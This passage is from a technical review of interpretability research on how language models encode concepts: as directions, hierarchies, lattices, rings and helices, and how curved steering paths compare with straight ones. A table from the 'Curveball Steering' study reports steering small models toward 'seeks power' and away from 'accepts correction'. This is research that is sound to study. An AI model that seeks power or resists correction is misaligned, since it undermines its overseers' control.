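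$$u\leftarrow Au+\beta,\qquad h\leftarrow A^{-\top}h$$

preserves the probabilities, because $(A^{-\top}h)\cdot(Au)=h\cdot u$ and $\beta$ adds the same amount to every score. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it can't favour one set of angles over another. Steck and colleagues found the same freedom in recommendation systems.

The change also makes the steering direction differ from the readout direction. A steering vector for gender must now be perpendicular to (1, 1), so it is (1, −1). Steering with the readout direction (1, 0) instead would raise the score of queen by 1, as intended, but also raise the score of roi by 1.

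Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in the linear changes of coordinates under which they hold. Any invertible change keeps parallel offsets parallel and keeps a plane a plane, such as one on which the months form a circle. Only rotation and uniform scaling preserve the cosines between offsets, and only rotation preserves lengths. Researchers can switch between these claims without noticing. In their 2024 study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues added a vector to hidden states, an operation that depends on the vector's length, and also removed the component along it, which depends only on its direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations as valid but object to treating them as evidence for the same object.

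They also show that the freedom to transform vectors without changing the model's output depends on the part of the network. Attention compares positions through the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Multiplying all queries in one attention unit by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose changes no output, so the angle between two keys has no fixed meaning. Some models also rotate these vectors to encode position, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Multiplying the queries and keys by these matrices doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

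### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues' remedy is to choose a different inner product. Any inner product has the form $\langle a,b\rangle=a^\top M b$, and the ordinary dot product is the case where $M$ is the identity matrix. They choose $M$ so that causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call the result a *causal inner product*. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying by $M$ then turns a readout direction into a steering vector:

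$$\bar h_W = M\,\bar u_W \quad\text{(up to scale)}.$$

The reason is short. Perpendicularity under the new inner product means $(M\bar u_W)\cdot\bar u_Z=0$, which is exactly what a steering vector must satisfy. In the changed example, the matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

makes (1, 0) and (1, 1) perpendicular, and multiplying (1, 0) by it gives (1, −1), the steering vector for gender.

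Nobody has a list of thousands of separable concepts from which to solve for $M$ in a real model. Park and colleagues estimate it from the vocabulary instead, on the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words. Learning that a random dictionary word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. They set all of these to 1, while admitting that they have no principle for doing so, and get

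$$M=\text{Cov}(u)^{-1},$$

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using this inner product is equivalent to *whitening* the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction and then taking ordinary dot products.

The formula works in the example, where the covariance matrix of the four changed vectors has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse is four times the $M$ above. It works because the four words cover each combination once. If French had no word for a queen and we deleted reine, the estimated cosine between gender and language would be 0.5. That cosine would still be the same before and after the change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. The method therefore removes the arbitrariness whether or not its assumption holds, but it makes separable concepts perpendicular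 only if it does.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if directions are allowed to overlap, the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Results in LLaMA-2 and beyond

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, most of them from BATS, in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs. For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and projected the pair's own offset onto that average. For 26 concepts, the offsets were much better aligned than those of random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats.

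Under the causal inner product, most concepts were nearly perpendicular, but related ones, such as the verb forms and the language pairs, had larger inner products with each other. The ordinary dot product gave fairly similar results in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues suspect this is because the starting values or some side effect of training keeps the model's unembedding vectors roughly evenly spread. The causal inner product helped most with word frequency, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the dot product. In Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, the dot product failed to reflect meaning, but the causal inner product still did.

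They tested readout on French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia. The direction from French to Spanish, which they computed from word pairs alone, separated the two languages, but the gender direction did not. To test steering, they multiplied the gender direction by $M$ and added the result to the last hidden state of prompts such as "Long live the". As they increased the strength, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word became "woman" rather than "queen".

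This steering test adds less evidence than it seems to, because at the last layer the change in the odds follows directly from the unembedding and is the same for every prompt. It confirms that the estimated directions have the predicted geometry, but it does not show that earlier layers use them. Park and colleagues leave those layers to future work.

The causal inner product remains in use, for example in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats values near zero as a sign that two language concepts are separable. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether it also helps transfer a concept from one language to another. They whitened the vectors for each language, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets, applied it to a concept's direction in the first language, and compared the result with the direction found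 in the second. As a control, they repeated this with covariance matrices that had the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, so that whitening rescaled the vectors by the same factors but along meaningless axes.

Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrices beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and the fake ones in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference). Neither kind of whitening helped noticeably. This counts against the idea that the axes of the covariance matrix have a meaning shared across languages. It does not test Park and colleagues' claim that separable concepts are perpendicular within one language.

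Acharya and colleagues also measured how concept directions line up with the axes along which the vocabulary varies. They ordered these axes from most to least variable. To capture half the squared length of a typical concept direction in the hidden states, they had to include axes that hold 93% of the total variance, compared with 76% for random directions. Offsets between unembedding vectors instead lay mostly along the high-variance axes. Acharya and colleagues suggest that transformers may move meaning into low-variance directions, where it interferes less with grammar. But the formula $\bar h_W=\text{Cov}(u)^{-1}\bar u_W$ already predicts a shift of this kind, because the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance axes and stretches the low-variance ones. This result may therefore support the theory that their first result seemed to undermine.

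### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts by requiring that steering towards "animal" not change the odds of a mammal versus a bird.

This means that, with a suitable choice of origin, every animal word must have the same dot product $b$ with the animal direction, and every other word must have 0. If dog lay further along the direction than parrot, steering towards "animal" would favour dog over parrot. The number $b$ gives the concept a length as well as a direction, so concepts can be added and subtracted. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, then becomes a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and one concept at each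 corner.

Park and colleagues also prove that a hierarchy produces right angles. For a concept $z$ that falls under $w$,

$$\ell_w\cdot(\ell_z-\ell_w)=0 ,$$

where $\ell$ denotes a concept's vector after whitening. Each child is its parent plus a perpendicular refinement. For instance, if animal is (2, 0), then mammal could be (2, 1) and bird (2, −1). The differences (0, 1) and (0, −1) are perpendicular to animal, while mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.6 because they share the animal component.

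They tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining words onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The projections for noun concepts were close to both values. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the projections of held-out members fell to about 0. The vector for "animal" thus generalises to animal words that were not used to estimate it.

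Steering between two parent concepts had large effects on them and small average effects on their children:

| Steered from, to | Change in log odds | Child concepts compared | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant, animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid, solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist, contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

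Some side effects do not appear in the averages. One standard deviation in the first row is a change of 1.22 in log odds, which multiplies the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile by more than three. The intended effect is far larger, a factor of about 170.

### Right angles from nonsense

Two random vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx0.02$. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the right angles and polytopes are therefore trivial. They applied the same method to categories that each contained about a hundred unrelated objects, and to an unembedding filled with random numbers. Both tests produced much the same pictures as the animal categories in Gemma.

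Their explanation starts with a language of only six tokens, a to f, in at least six dimensions. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular. Declare a, b and c to be "bleggs", and a by itself to be a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If each concept's vector is the average of its members, blegg is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and lant is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so

$$\text{blegg}\cdot(\text{lant}-\text{blegg})=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=0 .$$

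The right angle comes from the word lists, because the words listed for the child concept are also listed for the parent concept. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular, but most pairs will be nearly perpendicular. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, which is a polytope.

This criticism invalidates the polytope pictures but only part of the evidence for hierarchy, because Park and colleagues ran controls for the latter. When they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine between the replacement parent and the refinement was far from 0. A cosine of 0 is therefore not the default for unrelated concepts. This matches high-dimensional geometry, where if two unrelated vectors $c$ and $r$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $c-r$ and $r$ is −0.71.

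Nested word lists produce right angles by default, however. Shuffling the vectors left the right angles in place when the lists were complete, as expected from the blegg example. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that a child's words were no longer all in its parent's list. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This difference is the evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, rather than the right angle itself.

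Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy cluster around 0 on the axis for sadness, rather than at negative values. The theory predicts this, since joy words are not sadness words. The axis therefore can't distinguish the opposite of sadness from something unrelated to it, such as a carrot, which limits its use for steering in both directions.

### Hierarchy from word counts

The geometry of concepts can be real and still result simply from which words occur together. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often. They build on the theory of Karkada and colleagues, in which the dot products between word vectors reproduce a table of co-occurrence values.

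For example, flower and tree are plants, while bird and fish are animals. Suppose the dot product is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for two words in the same group and 0.1 for words in different groups. The difference between flower and tree is then perpendicular to bird, because 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and to fish for the same reason. It is also perpendicular to the sum of flower and tree, because 1 + 0.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 0. The difference between the two plants is therefore perpendicular to the contrast between plants and animals. The calculation uses only the dot products and does not involve steering or class membership.

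The table's eigenvectors give a further prediction, an order from coarse to fine. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 1.6; the contrast between plants and animals, (1, 1, −1, −1), has 1.2; and the contrasts within each group have 0.6. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for symmetrical trees of any depth whenever the values are positive and fall with distance. They found it in word2vec vectors for many parts of WordNet and in Gemma-2B's unembedding.

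This account explains more than the steering requirement does, because it applies to word2vec and predicts which contrasts are strongest. It also makes right angles weaker evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchy. The model might still use the geometry, whatever its origin.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The results so far concern the unembedding and single tokens. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the intermediate layers of four Llama and Qwen models, using names that take several tokens, such as Babe Ruth. For each level of a hierarchy, they used a linear map to approximate the model's computation from child to parent, such as completing "Osaka is part of" with "Japan". They then inverted the map to get a vector for "part of Japan" in the space of hidden states for places.

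They tested the vectors on branches they had not used to fit the maps, such as Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents. Accuracy is the share of children whose hidden state has its largest dot product with the correct parent's vector. For the intervention, they subtracted the vector of the true parent from the child's hidden states at every layer and added another's. It succeeded if the new parent became more likely than the old one. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the results were:

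| Domain | Accuracy | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| locations | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| people | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 |

This method changed Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer but left LeBron James's as basketball. A linear classifier did worse in every column, even though it had seen some of the test data.

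Both scores peaked when the maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,000 to 5,000. Different domains used largely different subspaces. The gap between readout and steering also appeared inside the network. A map fitted on one domain often classified another domain fairly well, but the interventions mostly failed there and almost never worked for some pairs of domains.

Sakata and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the arrangement within the subspaces is similar across domains. In each domain, the vectors cluster by branch and then spread out by depth. The researchers compared the shapes using a topological method that doesn't require matching individual points. Distances between two hierarchical domains were mostly 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews. However, the hierarchical points were averages that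 had passed through the fitted maps, while the nouns were raw hidden states. Some of the difference could come from that processing, so the common shape is less well established than the separate subspaces.

### Thresholds and lattices

Park and colleagues identify a concept with the words that fall under it. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, starts from attributes such as "can fly" and "lays eggs". Each attribute has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with vector $v$ has the attribute if

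$$v\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m .$$

Each attribute thus cuts the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. In a two-dimensional example, the first axis represents "lays eggs", the second represents "can fly", and both thresholds are 0. Eagle is at (1, 1), penguin at (1, −1) and bat at (−1, 1), so the egg-layers are eagle and penguin, and the flyers are eagle and bat. The *meet* of these two concepts has both attributes and contains only the eagle. Their *join* is the narrowest concept that covers both, which here contains all three animals. A *lattice* is a collection of concepts in which every pair has a meet and a join.

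Xiong proves that thresholds on directions always produce a lattice. But the proof uses only a table of yes-or-no answers, and any such table produces a lattice, even if the answers are random. The theorem is therefore not evidence about language models, and the case for the hypothesis depends on how well the directions recover the right table.

Xiong tested this on animals, plants, food, events and mental concepts in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The directions recovered the attributes with F1 scores (which combine missed and false detections) of 70 to 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions. GPT-4o supplied the attributes and the correct answers, so these scores partly measure agreement between language models.

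Predicting which concepts fall under which was harder. Scores ranged from 57 to 77%, and for plants in the Mistral model the method did worse than a simple baseline of average vectors (57.1% against 60.5%). The results for meets are the least convincing. Nothing is both a horse and a zebra, yet the top-ranked terms for their meet were horse, pony and stallion. For the join of dog and wolf, the method returned predator, canine and animal, which are sensible generalisations.

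## Concepts as circles and curves, 2022 to 2026

Most concepts that researchers have tested as directions have only a few possible values, whereas dates and locations have thousands of ordered values. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world and a timeline of history from the hidden states of Llama 2.

They collected six lists of names with known coordinates or dates, ran each name through the model, and recorded the hidden state at its last token. They then fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe accounts for on new names, for the 70-billion-parameter model:

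| Names | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped, so a linear probe can read the coordinates. But the map could come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A regression can still predict latitude well by giving France's direction a weight of 46 and Japan's a weight of 36, even though the model has no concept of latitude.

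To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time, then tested it on places in that country. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the true location than the place's own prediction, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. For historical figures from a missing century, the error hardly changed (0.115 to 0.119). They considered this weak evidence for real coordinates, since broader groups, such as continents, could produce the same result.

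A good linear probe does not show that dates lie on a straight line, since years spaced along a semicircle would also be in order from left to right. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) returned to the same data with a probe designed to find several smooth functions of the date, not just the date itself. In Llama 2 7B, the release dates of songs, books and films formed a curve.

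### Weekdays and months on a ring

In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that small transformers trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, arranged the numbers in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for circles in models trained on ordinary text.

Engels and colleagues first had to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional features side by side. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent, so a map might reduce to two features. Dog breeds with one axis each are also reducible, because a dog of one breed has a value of zero for all the others. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on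 each other however the axes are rotated. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point whose horizontal coordinate is 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0. Real data rarely meet either condition for reducibility exactly, so they measured how close each feature came.

To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. They then grouped directions with high cosine similarity. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups contained rings, one each for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, all in order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, respectively. Mistral 7B also had rings of weekdays and months.

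A ring would help a model answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 correctly answered 29 of 49 such questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral answered 31 and 125, and GPT-2 only 8 and 10. GPT-2 also has the ring, so a model can have it without being able to do the arithmetic.

For the two models that could do it, Engels and colleagues tested whether the ring matters. They trained a linear probe to map the hidden state of day number $\alpha$ to the point

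$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

They then moved the hidden state for "Monday" to another day's point on the ring and set everything else to the average over all prompts, so the model received only two numbers about the day. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points across the whole plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

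The ring from the autoencoder, which had not been fitted to these questions, worked nearly as well at layer 8. It also worked at layer 6, where the probe trained on layer 8 had almost no effect.

### Adding numbers on a helix

Numbers have a size, but they also have a last digit that repeats every ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in three models with six to eight billion parameters. They describe the hidden state of a number $a$ as

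$$h_a = C\,\big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big),$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. With one period, this is a helix, like a spiral staircase on which the number sets both the height and the angle. The full version has four circles that share one height.

Circles make addition possible by turning. Take 37 + 25. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 0.7 of a turn and 25 is at 0.5. Together they make 1.2 turns, which is the same position as 0.2, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, 0.37 and 0.25 add up to 0.62. A network can add the angles by multiplying coordinates, because

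$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y .$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, they describe these steps:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for $a+b$.
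4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

To test the first step, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's hidden state with the fitted helix for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer, compared with inserting the whole hidden state, its nine strongest principal components, or a polynomial with nine terms:

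| Problem | Whole state | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction, but it misses something the principal components retain for multiplication.

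The evidence for the third step is less direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the last token's hidden states fit the helix for $a+b$, and for the other two models they treat this as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm. But if models represent all numbers as helices, the answer would fit a helix however the model computed it. Other researchers have argued that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in specific neurons.

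Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 which month comes six months after August. The model represents months on a ring, but it finds the answer by adding numbers instead of moving around the ring. It adds six and eight to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because moving the hidden state around the ring changes which month goes into the calculation, whatever method the model uses to add.

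### Counting characters to break a line

To continue text with a fixed line width, a model must predict where each line ends, which is hard because it receives tokens rather than characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction.

The model first adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. It represents the running count as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions, and the line width as a position on a similar curve. Attention heads then compare the two positions using a dot product. On a curve, the dot product can peak where the positions match, whereas along a straight line it would keep growing with the count. The heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so the peak comes a certain number of characters before the end of the line. Several heads with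 different rotations together give a finer estimate of the space left.

Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. With five characters left, for example, "umbrella" needs a new line. Interventions on the hidden states supported this account. The researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the count when they appear in a line.

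### How word counts produce a ring

Karkada and colleagues derive rings like these from a table of co-occurrence values. The table's leading eigenvectors become the coordinates of word vectors. They assume *translation symmetry*, meaning that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January and March would occur together as often as June and August.

An example with the four seasons shows the consequence. Its table has 1 for a season with itself, 0.3 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. We can multiply the table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0), whose entries are for spring, summer, autumn and winter. The spring row gives 1 − 0 = 1, the summer row gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and the autumn and winter rows give −1 and 0. The result is the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Shifting it by one season gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which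 must have the same eigenvalue because the table's values follow the same pattern for every season. If we use the two lists as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie in order around a circle.

With more points, the two lists become a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year. Further pairs complete two cycles, three cycles and so on. For months in Wikipedia, the co-occurrence values fall off roughly exponentially with the interval. If the year has length 2 and the values fall by a factor of $e$ over a distance $s$, the squared size of the $n$th circle, in the limit of many evenly spaced points, is proportional to

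$$a_n^2=\frac{2s}{1+s^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

For $s=1$, or half a year, the sizes are:

| Cycles per year | $a_n^2$ | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 7% |
| all others | 0.057 | 18% |

A plot of the two strongest components therefore looks like a plain circle, but it leaves out about 41% of the variance. The smaller circles bend the ring into ripples in the other dimensions. For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, the theory predicts an open curve with similar ripples.

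These shapes matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and hidden states in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, although the theory usually gets their overall scale wrong. There are also some exceptions to the predicted shapes. The word vector for "May" is out of place because the word is also a verb. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia's heavy coverage of those years breaks the symmetry. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar hidden states because each digit is a separate token.

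### Removing the months from one another's company

The ring hardly depends on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues simulated removing these sentences by setting every month-to-month value in the table to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. The months still lay in order on a ring in the resulting 1,000-dimensional word vectors.

Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. December and January have similar relations to all such words, so they end up close together even if the table has no value for the pair. As with the deleted analogy pairs, the missing values (144 of the table's 625 million cells) are too few to disturb the leading eigenvectors. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to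 "seventeen" were not.

### Reading a line from waves

The theory also explains why linear probes can read dates and coordinates from curved representations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For a position $x$ between −1 and 1 on a ring,

$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin\pi x-\tfrac12\sin2\pi x+\tfrac13\sin3\pi x-\dots\Big).$$

A linear probe only has to find these weights. The first wave accounts for 61% of the variance in $x$, the first three for 83%, and the first ten for 94%. The strongest principal components contain the slowest waves, so a probe needs only a few components. We should therefore expect a high R², like those Gurnee and Tegmark reported, if places and dates lie on rippled surfaces and curves. Karkada and colleagues found such slow waves across the map of the United States, both in word vectors and in Gemma.

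### Geometry from a prompt

Word counts from training can't explain every arrangement. In *In-Context Learning of Representations*, Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid and gave a language model a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. With enough of this text, the words' hidden states rearranged to match the grid, although nothing in the training data would have put those words side by side. When the words were weekdays in a scrambled order, the new arrangement appeared in the hidden states, but the usual one remained dominant.

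In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used the same task with a five-by-five grid. The hidden states formed a sheet bent into a dome, which they attribute to the walk visiting the inner points more often than those at the edges.

The principle behind the calendar ring may still apply here, with the prompt in place of the training text. Neighbours on the grid occur together in the prompt, and using the slowest waves over a grid as coordinates arranges its points in a sheet. But the model's weights stay fixed, so its layers must produce this arrangement as they process the prompt, which the theory of word vectors does not cover.

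### Steering along the curve

Ordinary steering moves a hidden state in a straight line, so it cuts across a ring instead of following it. On a ring of the seven days of the week, Thursday is three sevenths of a turn from Monday. The midpoint of the straight path between them is 22% as far from the centre as the days are, in a region that corresponds to no day.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a straight line with steering along the ring. They fitted a smooth curve through the average hidden state for each answer at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1, then moved the state along the curve in 50 steps. On the curve, the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

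To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and calculated how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ was $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is 0 when they are identical. Averaged along the path, the distances were:

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
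| months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path was about 2.8 times better on average. They also searched for hidden states that would reproduce the ordinary sequence of outputs. In all four tasks, these states lay closer to the fitted curve than to the straight line.

Both paths start and end at the same points, however, so they differ only in between. The curved path helps someone who wants a partial change or doesn't know how far to push, but not someone who only wants to replace Monday with Thursday. The method also requires labelled examples and a known order, which concepts such as flattery or refusal lack.

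*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed part of this requirement by learning the geometry from the model's output probabilities. On the same distance measure, the new method did 12 times better than the older ones on weekdays and 2.4 times better on months, but worse on letters and ages. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because their method replaces all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, while the older ones change only a 64-dimensional part.

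Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried curved paths on broader traits in two small models. Their method adds products of coordinates to the hidden states, moves in a straight line in that larger space, and maps the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space. They report that it consistently beats straight-line steering, but their own results are mixed:

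| Trait | Llama 3.2, straight | Llama 3.2, curved | Phi-3.5, straight | Phi-3.5, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeks power | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| accepts correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| humorous | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| rude | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |

The first two rows show the rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The other rows show the rise in a score out of 100 given by a language model acting as judge. Across all eight traits and both models, the curved method did better in ten comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Most of the worse results were for tone of voice in Llama. Curvature may be one reason why straight-line steering fails for these traits, but this does not hold generally.

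### Between Monday and Tuesday

A fitted curve has points between the days, but the model may never use them. Engels and colleagues had found a hint that it does. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. The smooth steering results also suggested that the model uses these points. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested both findings, mainly in Llama 3.1.

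When they steered around the ring at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and shifting quickly in between. At layer 28, little computation remains before the output, so a gradual change in the hidden state produces a gradual change in the probabilities. At layer 2, the later layers can still move the state towards one day or another.

The shifts for time of day replicated, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the model's state halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the ring made the predicted time up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents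 the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

In sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state moved straight towards the centre of the circle as the two days became equally likely. Its angle from the nearest day hardly changed, so these sentences did not fill the gaps between days either. On web text, the points for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

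Weekdays are a favourable case for this objection because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also note that part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names.

### Curves made of directions

A ring is compatible with some versions of the linear representation hypothesis. It lies in a plane, and a linear probe can read each of its two coordinates along a single direction. Engels and colleagues accept that their rings are linear in this sense and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They propose that a hidden state is a sum of many features, each of which may have a few dimensions.

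Each of the seven days can even have its own direction. If we space the days evenly around a unit circle and draw an arrow from the centre to each one, Wednesday's arrow has a dot product of 1 with Wednesday's point, 0.62 with Tuesday's and Thursday's, −0.22 with Monday's and Friday's, and −0.90 with Saturday's and Sunday's. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Wednesday from the other six days. Seven overlapping directions and a ring with seven points describe the same hidden states, and we can't determine which description is better from a linear probe for a single day.

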